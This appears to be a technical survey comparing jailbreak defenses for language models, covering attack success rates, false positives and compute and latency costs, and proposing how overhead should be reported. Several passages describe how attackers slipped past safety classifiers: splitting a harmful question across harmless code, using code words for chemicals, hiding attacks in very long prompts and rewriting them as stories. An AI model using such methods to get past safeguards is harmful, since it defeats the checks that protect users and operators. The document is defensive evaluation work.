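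| Defense | Altered copies | Average ASR, fluent single-turn jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 10 | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | – | 13.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 7 | 16.0% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 7 | 10.7% |
| Perplexity filter | – | 11.5% |

Pratap and colleagues give no running times, but the number of copies indicates that SmoothLLM multiplies the computation by about ten. On average, it gave no benefit against these attacks.

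The researchers also conclude that defenses can make models less safe, because adding a defense raised the attack success rate in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense. The evidence for this is weaker because five of the 11 involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter. These defenses can only block a prompt or let it through unchanged, so they can't turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, so random variation or judging errors can apparently produce differences of that size.

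The largest increase in the audit was from 24% to 38%, for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM. Tested alone, it is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but one or two such results would be expected by chance among 30 comparisons. The *SoK* survey's similar finding comes from a single attack. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that typos weaken a model's refusals.

The model mattered more than the defense in these tests. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, and nearly all the successful jailbreaks were against Phi-4 and Granite. Granite complied with 56% of the prompts. Replacing it with one of those four models would have prevented more jailbreaks than any of the defenses, with no extra calls. But this advantage didn't extend to the multi-turn attacks, which succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 76% of the time despite the monitor.

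### Which rankings agree

The next table compares the studies on the three defenses that appear in more than one of them with seemingly conflicting results. Each cell shows the average attack success rate without and with the defense.

| Study and model | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 83% → 67% | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama 2-7B | 10% → 5% | – | – |
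| Wang and colleagues, Vicuna-13B | 65% → 57% | 65% → 54% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 24% → 24% | 24% → 30% | – |
| Li and colleagues, three models | 35% → 21% | 35% → 7% | 35% → 4% |
| Pratap and colleagues, six models | 13% → 12% | 13% → 15% | 13% → 13% |

The studies disagree about SmoothLLM mostly because they tested different attacks. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GCG and the random-search attack accounted for three-quarters of the successes against undefended models. Both attacks rely on suffixes found by search, which SmoothLLM and erase-and-check were designed to defeat. GCG is only one of the survey's nine attacks, and the audit included no such suffixes. The audit and the survey are therefore better guides than the table's 7% and 4% for an operator who expects mostly copied role-play prompts.

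The studies agree more closely on other points. The perplexity filter was among the fastest defenses in each study that timed it, and it protected mostly by stopping suffix attacks. GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff were among the slowest in both studies that timed them, although the studies differ on which of the two was slower. SelfDefend protected better with its intent question than with its direct question in both the survey and the *SelfGrader* tests.

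Authorship also affects the rankings. SafeDecoding, SecurityLingua and SelfGrader each have the best overall results in the paper that introduced it. The survey shares several authors with SelfDefend, whose intent version ranks third in the survey's composite score. Only Pratap and colleagues tested no defense of their own. No study here compares SafeDecoding, SecurityLingua and SelfGrader with one another, so their relative order is unknown.

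### Defenses that lose on both cost and robustness

A defense is a poor choice if another one takes less compute and is more robust under the same conditions. SmoothLLM is the clearest example. In the survey, Prompt Guard had a lower attack success rate than SmoothLLM on both models, caused less delay and fewer false positives, and needed almost no extra memory. SecurityLingua was also faster and more robust than SmoothLLM in the tests by Li and colleagues, with no loss of accuracy. SmoothLLM's remaining advantage is that it needs no second model and no training.

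With both models that Xu and colleagues tested, SafeDecoding took less time than paraphrasing, let fewer attacks through and produced higher-quality answers. Self-examination also took less time than paraphrasing and let fewer attacks through, but on Llama 2 it blocked so many ordinary answers that the quality score fell to 1.3, so paraphrasing would still be the better of the two there. Self-Reminder took less time than retokenization and let fewer attacks through with both models.

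In the survey, Llama Guard's prompt check does worse than Prompt Guard on every measure except delay, which is almost the same for both. The *SelfGrader* timing contradicts the similar delays, but Meta's measurement makes the survey's figure more believable. Prompt Guard still has the weaknesses described earlier, such as missing translated requests.

Li and colleagues found that erase-and-check used about twice as many tokens and took about twice as long as SmoothLLM, but fewer attacks succeeded and accuracy hardly changed.

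GuardReasoner is slow, but no other defense in the survey had a lower average attack success rate. On Llama-3, its prompt check lowered the rate by only 1.5 percentage points more than SelfDefend's intent question did, with a similar number of false positives. On Vicuna, the gap was 4.3 points. GuardReasoner's delay is near the slow end of the survey's scale and SelfDefend's is near the fast end, so an operator would have to value those few points highly to choose GuardReasoner.

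## Costs reported from deployed systems

The comparisons in the previous section used benchmark prompts. Companies that run defenses on live services can measure how long real prompts are, how delay grows with load and how often a defense blocks ordinary users. But they keep their model sizes secret, choose their own baselines and calculate their own costs. Outsiders can check whether a company's figures are consistent, but they can't repeat the measurements.

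### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that Anthropic trains to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one classifier that reads the prompt and another that scores the answer after every token. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, and the software stops the model if the score passes a threshold. In one test, about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts produced harmful information before the stop.

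Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later, more practical version, which was not the system tested for those 3,000 hours, used classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Its reported inference overhead was 23.7%.

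Sharma and colleagues calculated the overhead from token prices and did not measure running time. They took 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens each model would read and write, and applied Anthropic's public price per token. The average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600.

The overhead depends heavily on those lengths. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, as in the earlier price example, reading makes up 86% of the main model's cost on this traffic. The classifiers have to read the same text, so an overhead of 23.7% implies that reading a token with them costs about 27% as much as reading it with the main model. With the running example's 200-token prompt and 400-token answer, the same classifiers would add only about 7%.

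Written reasoning also adds little to the relative overhead when prompts are long. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done both checks itself with one-token verdicts, the overhead would have been about 89% by the same calculation. When the team had it reason first, it wrote an average of 233 tokens about the prompt and 250 about the answer, which would raise the overhead to about 100%. The user would still have to wait several seconds for that reasoning at the running example's speeds.

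### The exchange classifier and the cascade

Attackers later found two ways around this design. Some scattered a harmful question across harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so the answer looked harmless on its own.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer every few tokens in the context of that prompt, reusing cached results to avoid rereading everything. This used 50% more compute than the previous system because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one.

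To reduce compute, the team built a two-stage cascade. The first classifier screens all exchanges and passes about 10% of them to a second one about three times its size. The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe. The table compares all four systems, with the compute of the last-generation pair set to 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

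| System | Compute | Traffic escalated | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | – | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | About 10% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier (150 / 27.8), and most of the published figures fit the cascade formula. If running the second stage on all traffic takes c units of compute, the first stage takes c/3 and the escalated exchanges add 0.10c, for a total of 0.433c. The first stage is then 77% of the total, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Setting 0.433c equal to 27.8 makes c about 64.

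By this calculation, screening reduced computation by a factor of 2.3 compared with running the second stage on everything. The rest of the 5.4-fold reduction came from more efficient serving and a newer classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The team credits the new classifier with a threefold reduction, but the other figures give 150 / 64, or about 2.3.

### A probe as the first stage

The final system's probe scores each token for harmfulness using a learned weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The system keeps a running average of the scores so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

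When the average passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange too, and the software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on stored attacks, the probe and the classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, probably because they tend to make different mistakes.

If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula predicts a total of 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, which matches the published figure. The final system therefore needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which needed the most of the four. It needs 8 times less than the first cascade and about 29 times less than the last generation.

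Compute savings were larger in the laboratory than in production. On a fixed set of attack exchanges, a similar cascade was more robust than the small classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute needed to run that classifier on every exchange. In production, where 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the equivalent figure is about one eighteenth.

Anthropic reports that running the system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to the main model's compute, a comparison that none of the ratios above gives. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, so the same classifiers probably add a higher percentage to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they protected in the production test. Part of the fall from 23.7% to 1% may also come from using a larger model as the baseline. Multiplying 23.7% by 3.5% gives 0.8%, which makes the 1% plausible, but the "last generation" in the table isn't exactly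 the system for which Sharma and colleagues reported 23.7%.

The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries. Some flagged queries may have been genuine attacks, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

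Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This was the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but the ranking is uncertain because there were so few discoveries. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

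Anthropic's researchers report no measured delays for any of these systems. In their earlier study of probes, Cunningham and colleagues argue that a probe can score an answer as the model writes it, whereas a separate classifier runs at least one pass behind.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a similar design, in which probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from one middle layer and need less than a ten-thousandth of the compute required to have a language model judge each prompt.

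The researchers compared methods by a weighted error rate that counts blocking an ordinary request ten times as much as missing an attack. The probe they chose scored 2.64%, between Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and the smaller Flash-Lite (3.71%). A cascade that sent 8% of prompts from the probe to Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

They also report that a cascade can do better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were the same length, escalating 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The reported cost may be lower because the cascade was set to escalate fewer prompts, or because the escalated prompts were shorter than average.

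A probe that works on short prompts can fail on very long ones. The team hid attacks in prompts containing hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, much as a whole-prompt perplexity filter can miss a short suffix. The chosen probe, which scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times as much compute.

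The chosen probe did worse on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It missed 42% of these, while Flash missed 21%. Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this work, but these figures all come from prepared test sets, some built from real user traffic. They don't measure how many live requests the probes escalate or block.

### OpenAI's safety reasoning

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports much higher compute use, with safety reasoning taking up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Because this is a share of the total, the equivalent overhead is larger. If safety reasoning takes 16 units out of 100, it adds 19% to the other 84, which is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first version.

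OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that reasons about whether content complies with a written policy before giving a verdict. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, so the reasoning model doesn't have to read everything. For images and for the video generator Sora 2, it checks the output step by step during generation. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, but this is the highest figure among them and may not reflect the share in ordinary chat.

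OpenAI has also released open models that work in a similar way, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI warns in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that these models can take a lot of time and compute, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still be more accurate. The larger model did no better than the smaller one on two standard moderation tests. Both had an F1 score of 82.9% on one test, and on the other the smaller model scored 79.9% and the larger 79.3%.

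### Response times at Uber

Pal and colleagues (October 2026) report waiting time instead of compute for Persona Guardrail, the check at Uber described earlier. The guardrail decides whether a request, and then the answer, falls within the job of a particular customer-facing agent. At loads of 5 to 50 queries per second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. At 30 queries per second, the slowest 1% took longer than the team's 100-millisecond target. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

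Much of the speed comes from the one-token verdict and the cached preamble described earlier. A router sends each request to a machine that already has the preamble cached.

The choice of model also reduces the computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The server still needs memory for all 30 billion, but Uber stores them in an 8-bit format that takes half the space of the usual 16 bits.

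Smaller models were not a good substitute. In the team's selection test, Qwen2.5-3B was slightly faster than the chosen model but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, compared with 99% to 100%. Qwen3-8B took almost twice as long and approved 85% to 93%. The chosen model also approved more generic attacks than Qwen3-8B, 15% compared with 7%.

The software rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens before it reaches the accelerator. This keeps a few long prompts from slowing down other requests, but it turns away 2.1% of production traffic. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests, so the length limit may inconvenience more users than the model's mistakes do.

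The published times for the same model are hard to reconcile. Its median was 95 milliseconds in the selection test, about four times the later figure. The team credits its new serving design with a reduction of about 30%, which would only bring 95 milliseconds down to about 67. The selection test may have included network time or used longer inputs. An operator planning a similar system should therefore not expect users to see a delay of only 19 to 25 milliseconds. Each exchange also needs two checks, and the second holds back the answer until it is complete.

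In production, the guardrail wrongly allowed less than 2% of the requests and answers it should have blocked. On the team's own benchmark, which includes many requests that would suit a different agent, it wrongly allowed 4.7% and wrongly blocked 3.6%. Live traffic probably contains fewer such hard cases. It may also contain few determined attackers, so the team tested attacks separately, using language models to write them. The guardrail blocked more than 85% of attacks from the most capable model, even when that model had the exact list of permitted requests. This result may overstate how well the guardrail resists attacks, because the attacking models often refused to write them.

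## How to report overhead so that figures compare across hardware and models

Published overhead figures for the same defense can differ by a factor of more than 70. The SmoothLLM paper reports that running ten altered copies of a prompt adds roughly 17% to the response time of Vicuna-13B. Yin and colleagues, who compared SmoothLLM with DoubtProbe, measured an increase of 1,307% with Qwen2.5-72B. In the first test, the GPU processed the copies in batches. In the second, the response time was 14 times as long as without the defense, which suggests that the copies ran one after another. Both figures can be correct, but readers can compare them only if each comes with a description of the test.

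### Model size, hardware and traffic

The same defense usually adds a smaller percentage to the running time of a slower model. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) timed one defense on five models that read text and images. The defense uses a small detector to score the risk of each prompt, then refuses the riskiest prompts, leaves the safest unchanged, and adds examples of safe behavior to those in between.

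| Model | Without defense | With defense | Added time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.74 s | 0.87 s | 0.13 s | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.96 s | 1.11 s | 0.15 s | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.34 s | 1.52 s | 0.18 s | 13.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.11 s | 2.34 s | 0.23 s | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2.86 s | 3.13 s | 0.27 s | 9.4% |

The added time doubles between the top and bottom rows, although the researchers attribute the falling percentage to the detector's nearly constant running time. A fixed 0.08 seconds plus 7% of the undefended time matches all five rows to within about 0.01 seconds. The fixed part is probably the detector, and the rest may be the time the main model needs to read the added examples. Assuming that the 0.13 seconds measured on the smallest model stays constant would give a predicted overhead of 4.5% on the largest, half the true figure.

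Parameter count is also a poor guide to speed. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has only about 3 billion active parameters but took more than twice as long as the 8-billion-parameter model. A report should therefore give total parameters, active parameters and the measured time without the defense.

Spare hardware can reduce the measured delay to zero. Min and colleagues ran three guards on encrypted prompts, and with a second GPU, none of them added any delay. But the extra memory they needed varied widely, from about 5 gigabytes for JBShield, which examines the main model's internal activations, to 140 for a separate copy of Llama Guard, with GradSafe at 110. With one GPU or very short answers, the delays might have differed as much as the memory did.

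The choice of test prompts can make a weak defense look fast. Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on Capability-Routed Guard that many attacks stop as soon as they succeed. Suppose each attempt takes 10 seconds and the attacker gives up after 20 attempts. A defense that fails on the second attempt is then timed at 20 seconds, while one that never fails is timed at 200 seconds.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by timing only the attacks that each defense stopped, but this meant that each defense was timed on different prompts. SecurityLingua, for example, stopped 9% of CoT-Hijacking attacks, while Capability-Routed Guard stopped 88%. SecurityLingua was also one of the two slowest defenses in their test, although its inventors had measured an extra delay of only 25 milliseconds. This is probably because Liu and colleagues measured total time, which for SecurityLingua always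 includes running the main model. A fairer test would time every defense on the same prompts, whatever the outcome, and subtract the time the model takes without a defense.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extra seconds | The wait of one user | Computation that runs in parallel; effects of other hardware and loads |
| Response-time ratio | Rough comparison between fast and slow machines | The length of the undefended response, which can change the ratio by itself |
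| Tokens | Estimates for any hardware | The size of the model that processes them; the slower speed of writing |
| Calls | Finding steps that must wait for one another | The length of each call; reuse of cached text |
| Floating-point operations | Total computation by models of different sizes | Time spent fetching weights and caches from memory |
| Peak memory | Whether a guard fits on the GPU | Time; memory that software reserves but doesn't need |
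| Money | An operator's bill | Price changes that have nothing to do with the defense |

Counting calls can overstate the cost of a guard that reuses its KV cache. ARBITER, the reasoning guard from Islam and colleagues, writes its three-part argument, its choice of winner and its verdict in five steps. All five continue from the same cache, so the guard processes the prompt only once. Treating the steps as five separate calls would count a 200-token prompt as 1,000 tokens.

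A defense can also add different percentages to cost and response time. RA-LLM, for example, would increase the bill by a much larger percentage than the response time.

The time per generated token (ATGR) that Xu and colleagues used misses some of these costs. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, therefore add two ratios:

token-number ratio = tokens generated with the defense / tokens generated without it

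first-token ratio = time to first token with the defense / time to first token without it

The token-number ratio includes the work of a second model that runs in parallel, even if that model adds little delay. The first-token ratio measures how much longer a user waits before they can start reading. The next table gives both ratios, plus the ratio of total response times, for the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer. Its first-token ratio is based on the first text the user can see.

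| Defense | Token-number ratio | First-token ratio | Response-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity score | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Prompt check with reasoning | 1.51 | 207 | 1.51 |
| One-word answer check | 1.01 | 408 | 1.02 |
| Erase-and-check, 20-token suffixes | 1.26 | 31 | 1.07 |
| Ten copies, one batch | 10 | 410 | 1.02 |

No single column is enough. The response-time ratio is the same for the one-word answer check and the ten copies, although the copies generate about ten times as many tokens. The token-number ratio excludes the tokens the model reads, so erase-and-check scores only 1.26 even though it increases the total number of tokens by 858%. The first-token ratio makes small delays look large when the undefended wait is short. For example, the perplexity score doubles that wait, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 seconds.

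Reports of first-token latency also need to say whether they measure when the model generates the token or when the user sees it. Self-Sanitize, a defense Fu and colleagues designed to prevent leaks of private information, monitors the model's activations during writing and has the model revise a passage when signs of a leak persist. It holds back the latest tokens so that it can still withdraw them. The researchers report increases of only 2% in generation overhead and 8% in first-token latency. With a short prompt, waiting for even one more token could nearly double the time before the user sees the first, so the 8% probably refers to when the model generates it.

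For an agent that carries out tasks, the time per token is a poor measure of the total delay. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards on a simulated household agent in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. An episode is one task, from the instruction to the last action, and their latency ratio is the average time per episode with the guard divided by the average without it. They also measured the ratio on the attacks each guard intercepted, and the time the guard itself took.

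| Guard | Ratio, safe tasks | Ratio, intercepted attacks | Guard's own time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, a classifier that reads the instruction | 0.96 | 0.06–0.24 | Below 1 s |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules applied to each action | 1.03 | 0.51–1.15 | 0.00 s |
| RoboGuard, which checks the plan and can request a new one | 2.77 | Up to 3.81 | 7.59 s |
| RoboSafe, which reasons about each action | 4.45 | 0.86–2.61 | 22.81 s |

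An episode ends early when a guard intercepts it, so wrongly stopping safe tasks lowers the average. EMBGuard's ratio of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the guard makes the agent work faster. Suppose a guard adds 5% to the time of every task it allows and wrongly stops 20% of tasks after 5% of their usual time. The ratio is then 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.85, and more false positives would lower it further. RoboSafe's ratio was 4.45 even though it stopped 91% of the safe tasks, which should have lowered it.

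AgentSpec has the opposite discrepancy. Its rules take almost no time to run, but it intervenes only after the agent has made a plan and carried out part of it. An intercepted attack therefore still takes at least half as long as an unguarded episode.

### A timing protocol in detail

Yin and colleagues describe their timing method for DoubtProbe more fully than most teams do. They timed each request from the call to the defense until the final decision and any answer came back. They randomly chose five harmless and five harmful prompts, ran one warm-up prompt for each defense, and then timed every prompt three times. They alternated between defenses and sent one request at a time.

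Several of these choices prevent errors that could distort a comparison. End-to-end timing includes software overhead and every step of the defense. The warm-up excludes one-time loading time, which may have inflated the ten-second measurement of Prompt Guard described earlier. Alternating between defenses prevents a slow hour on the server from affecting only one of them. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so answer length should hardly change between repeats.

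The 30 timings per defense come from ten prompts, each run three times. The repeats measure only how much the machine's speed varies, so the sample size for estimating how overhead varies between prompts is ten. The researchers planned to report means, medians and the slowest cases separately for harmless and harmful prompts, but their main comparison gives only one percentage per defense.

Some of those percentages are hard to explain by the computation involved. Self-Reminder only adds a few sentences to the prompt, yet it increased the response time by 22%, while DoubtProbe, which makes four extra model calls, increased it by 5%. Xu and colleagues found that Self-Reminder added only 1% to the time per token. It may have made the answers longer, which would increase the end-to-end time but not ATGR. The test used only ten prompts, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

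The three versions of Llama Guard increased response time by 33% to 50%, but the researchers accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to outside hosts. The figures therefore include network delay and depend on unknown hardware, so they don't show how long Llama Guard would take on the server that ran the other defenses.

In the study that reported the 1,307% increase for SmoothLLM, the defense also blocked 96% of harmless prompts, far more than the 11–13% estimated from the *SoK* survey. The increase may therefore describe a configuration that no operator would use. A report should take its overhead, attack success rate and false positive rate from the same configuration so that readers can notice such problems.

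### Percentiles, load and margins of error

An average or a median gives little information about the slowest requests. Half of requests finish within the median time, and 99% finish within the 99th percentile time. At Uber, the slowest 1% of checks took at least three times as long as the median check.

Slow calls matter more for defenses that make many calls per request. If each call independently has a 1% chance of being slow, a chain of four calls includes at least one slow call in 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of requests. A vote over ten parallel copies has to wait for the slowest copy, so 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of requests are slow. A report on such a defense needs the 99th-percentile latency measured over complete requests, because adding or averaging the percentiles of single calls gives the wrong answer.

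Estimating the 99th percentile takes many requests. A sample of 30 independent timings has a 74% chance of containing none from the slowest 1%. Even with 1,000 timings the estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of about 95% running from the 17th-slowest time to the 4th-slowest.

Researchers can attach a similar margin to the average. The best way is to time each prompt with and without the defense and calculate the difference for each prompt:

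95% confidence interval ≈ average difference ± t × standard deviation of the differences / √number of prompts

The factor t is about 2 for large samples and 2.26 for ten prompts. Suppose a defense adds 5% on average, and the standard deviation between prompts is 10 percentage points. Ten prompts give an interval from −2% to 12%, so the test can't establish that the defense slows the model down. A hundred prompts give 3% to 7%.

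A report also needs to state how it averages overhead. If a defense adds half a second to a 1-second response and to a 10-second response, the total time rises from 11 to 12 seconds, or 9%, but the average of the two percentage increases, 50% and 5%, is 27.5%.

Load can change the result even more. In the simplest model of a queue, a server handles one request at a time, and both the arrivals and the processing times are random:

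average time = processing time / (1 − share of time the server is busy)

At 50% load, a defense that increases processing time by 5% increases average response time, including the wait in the queue, by about 11%. At 90% load, the same defense increases average response time by 91%, because the server is busy 94.5% of the time. Language-model servers process requests in batches, so these percentages don't apply to them directly, but their queues also grow quickly near full capacity.

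A test that sends each request only after the previous one has finished, as the DoubtProbe test did, can't detect this effect. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI systems, has a server scenario in which requests arrive at random times. The score is the highest request rate at which the system still meets a latency limit. Its offline scenario makes all requests available at once and measures only throughput. Reports on defenses need to separate latency from throughput in the same way. ARBITER's time per prompt in large batches, for example, helps an operator plan capacity but doesn't show how long a user waits.

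### A minimum report

The table below lists what a reader needs to compare defenses, using an invented defense and invented figures. In this defense, a small guard model reads each prompt and replies with one word before the main model starts.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | One H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, shared by the main model and the guard |
| Serving software | vLLM, with version number and settings; 16-bit weights |
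| Model and guard size | 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, all active for every token |
| Average lengths | Main model reads 200 tokens and writes 400; guard reads 250 and writes 1 |
| Batch and load | Batches of up to 64; 10 requests per second, arriving at random times |
| Test prompts | 2,000 harmless prompts and 500 attacks, run separately after a warm-up |
| Undefended baseline, harmless prompts | First visible text: median 40 ms, 99th percentile 120 ms. Complete answer: average 4.00 s |
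| Latency with defense, harmless prompts | First visible text: median 63 ms, 99th percentile 210 ms. Complete answer: average 4.05 s |
| Latency, attacks | Complete response: average 3.10 s without the defense and 0.80 s with it |
| Compute | 0.5 trillion extra operations per harmless request, or 5% of the main model's 9.6 trillion |
| Memory | 3 gigabytes: 2 for the guard's weights and 1 for its cache |
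| Attack success rate | 40% without the defense, 12% with it (95% interval 9–15%), with the judge named |
| False positive rate | 2.0%, or 40 of 2,000 prompts (95% interval 1.5–2.7%) |

Both rows of times for harmless prompts cover only the 1,960 prompts that the guard allowed. Including the 40 it wrongly blocked would lower the average, as false positives can for household agents.

From this table, someone could truthfully report that the defense adds 1% to the time for a complete answer, 5% to the computation or 58% to the median wait for the first text. By pooling equal numbers of harmless prompts and attacks, they could also report that it cuts the average response time by 32%, from 3.55 to about 2.43 seconds. With separate figures for harmless prompts and attacks, an operator can calculate the average for a service's actual traffic. If 1% of prompts are attacks, the average response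 time rises by about 0.7%.
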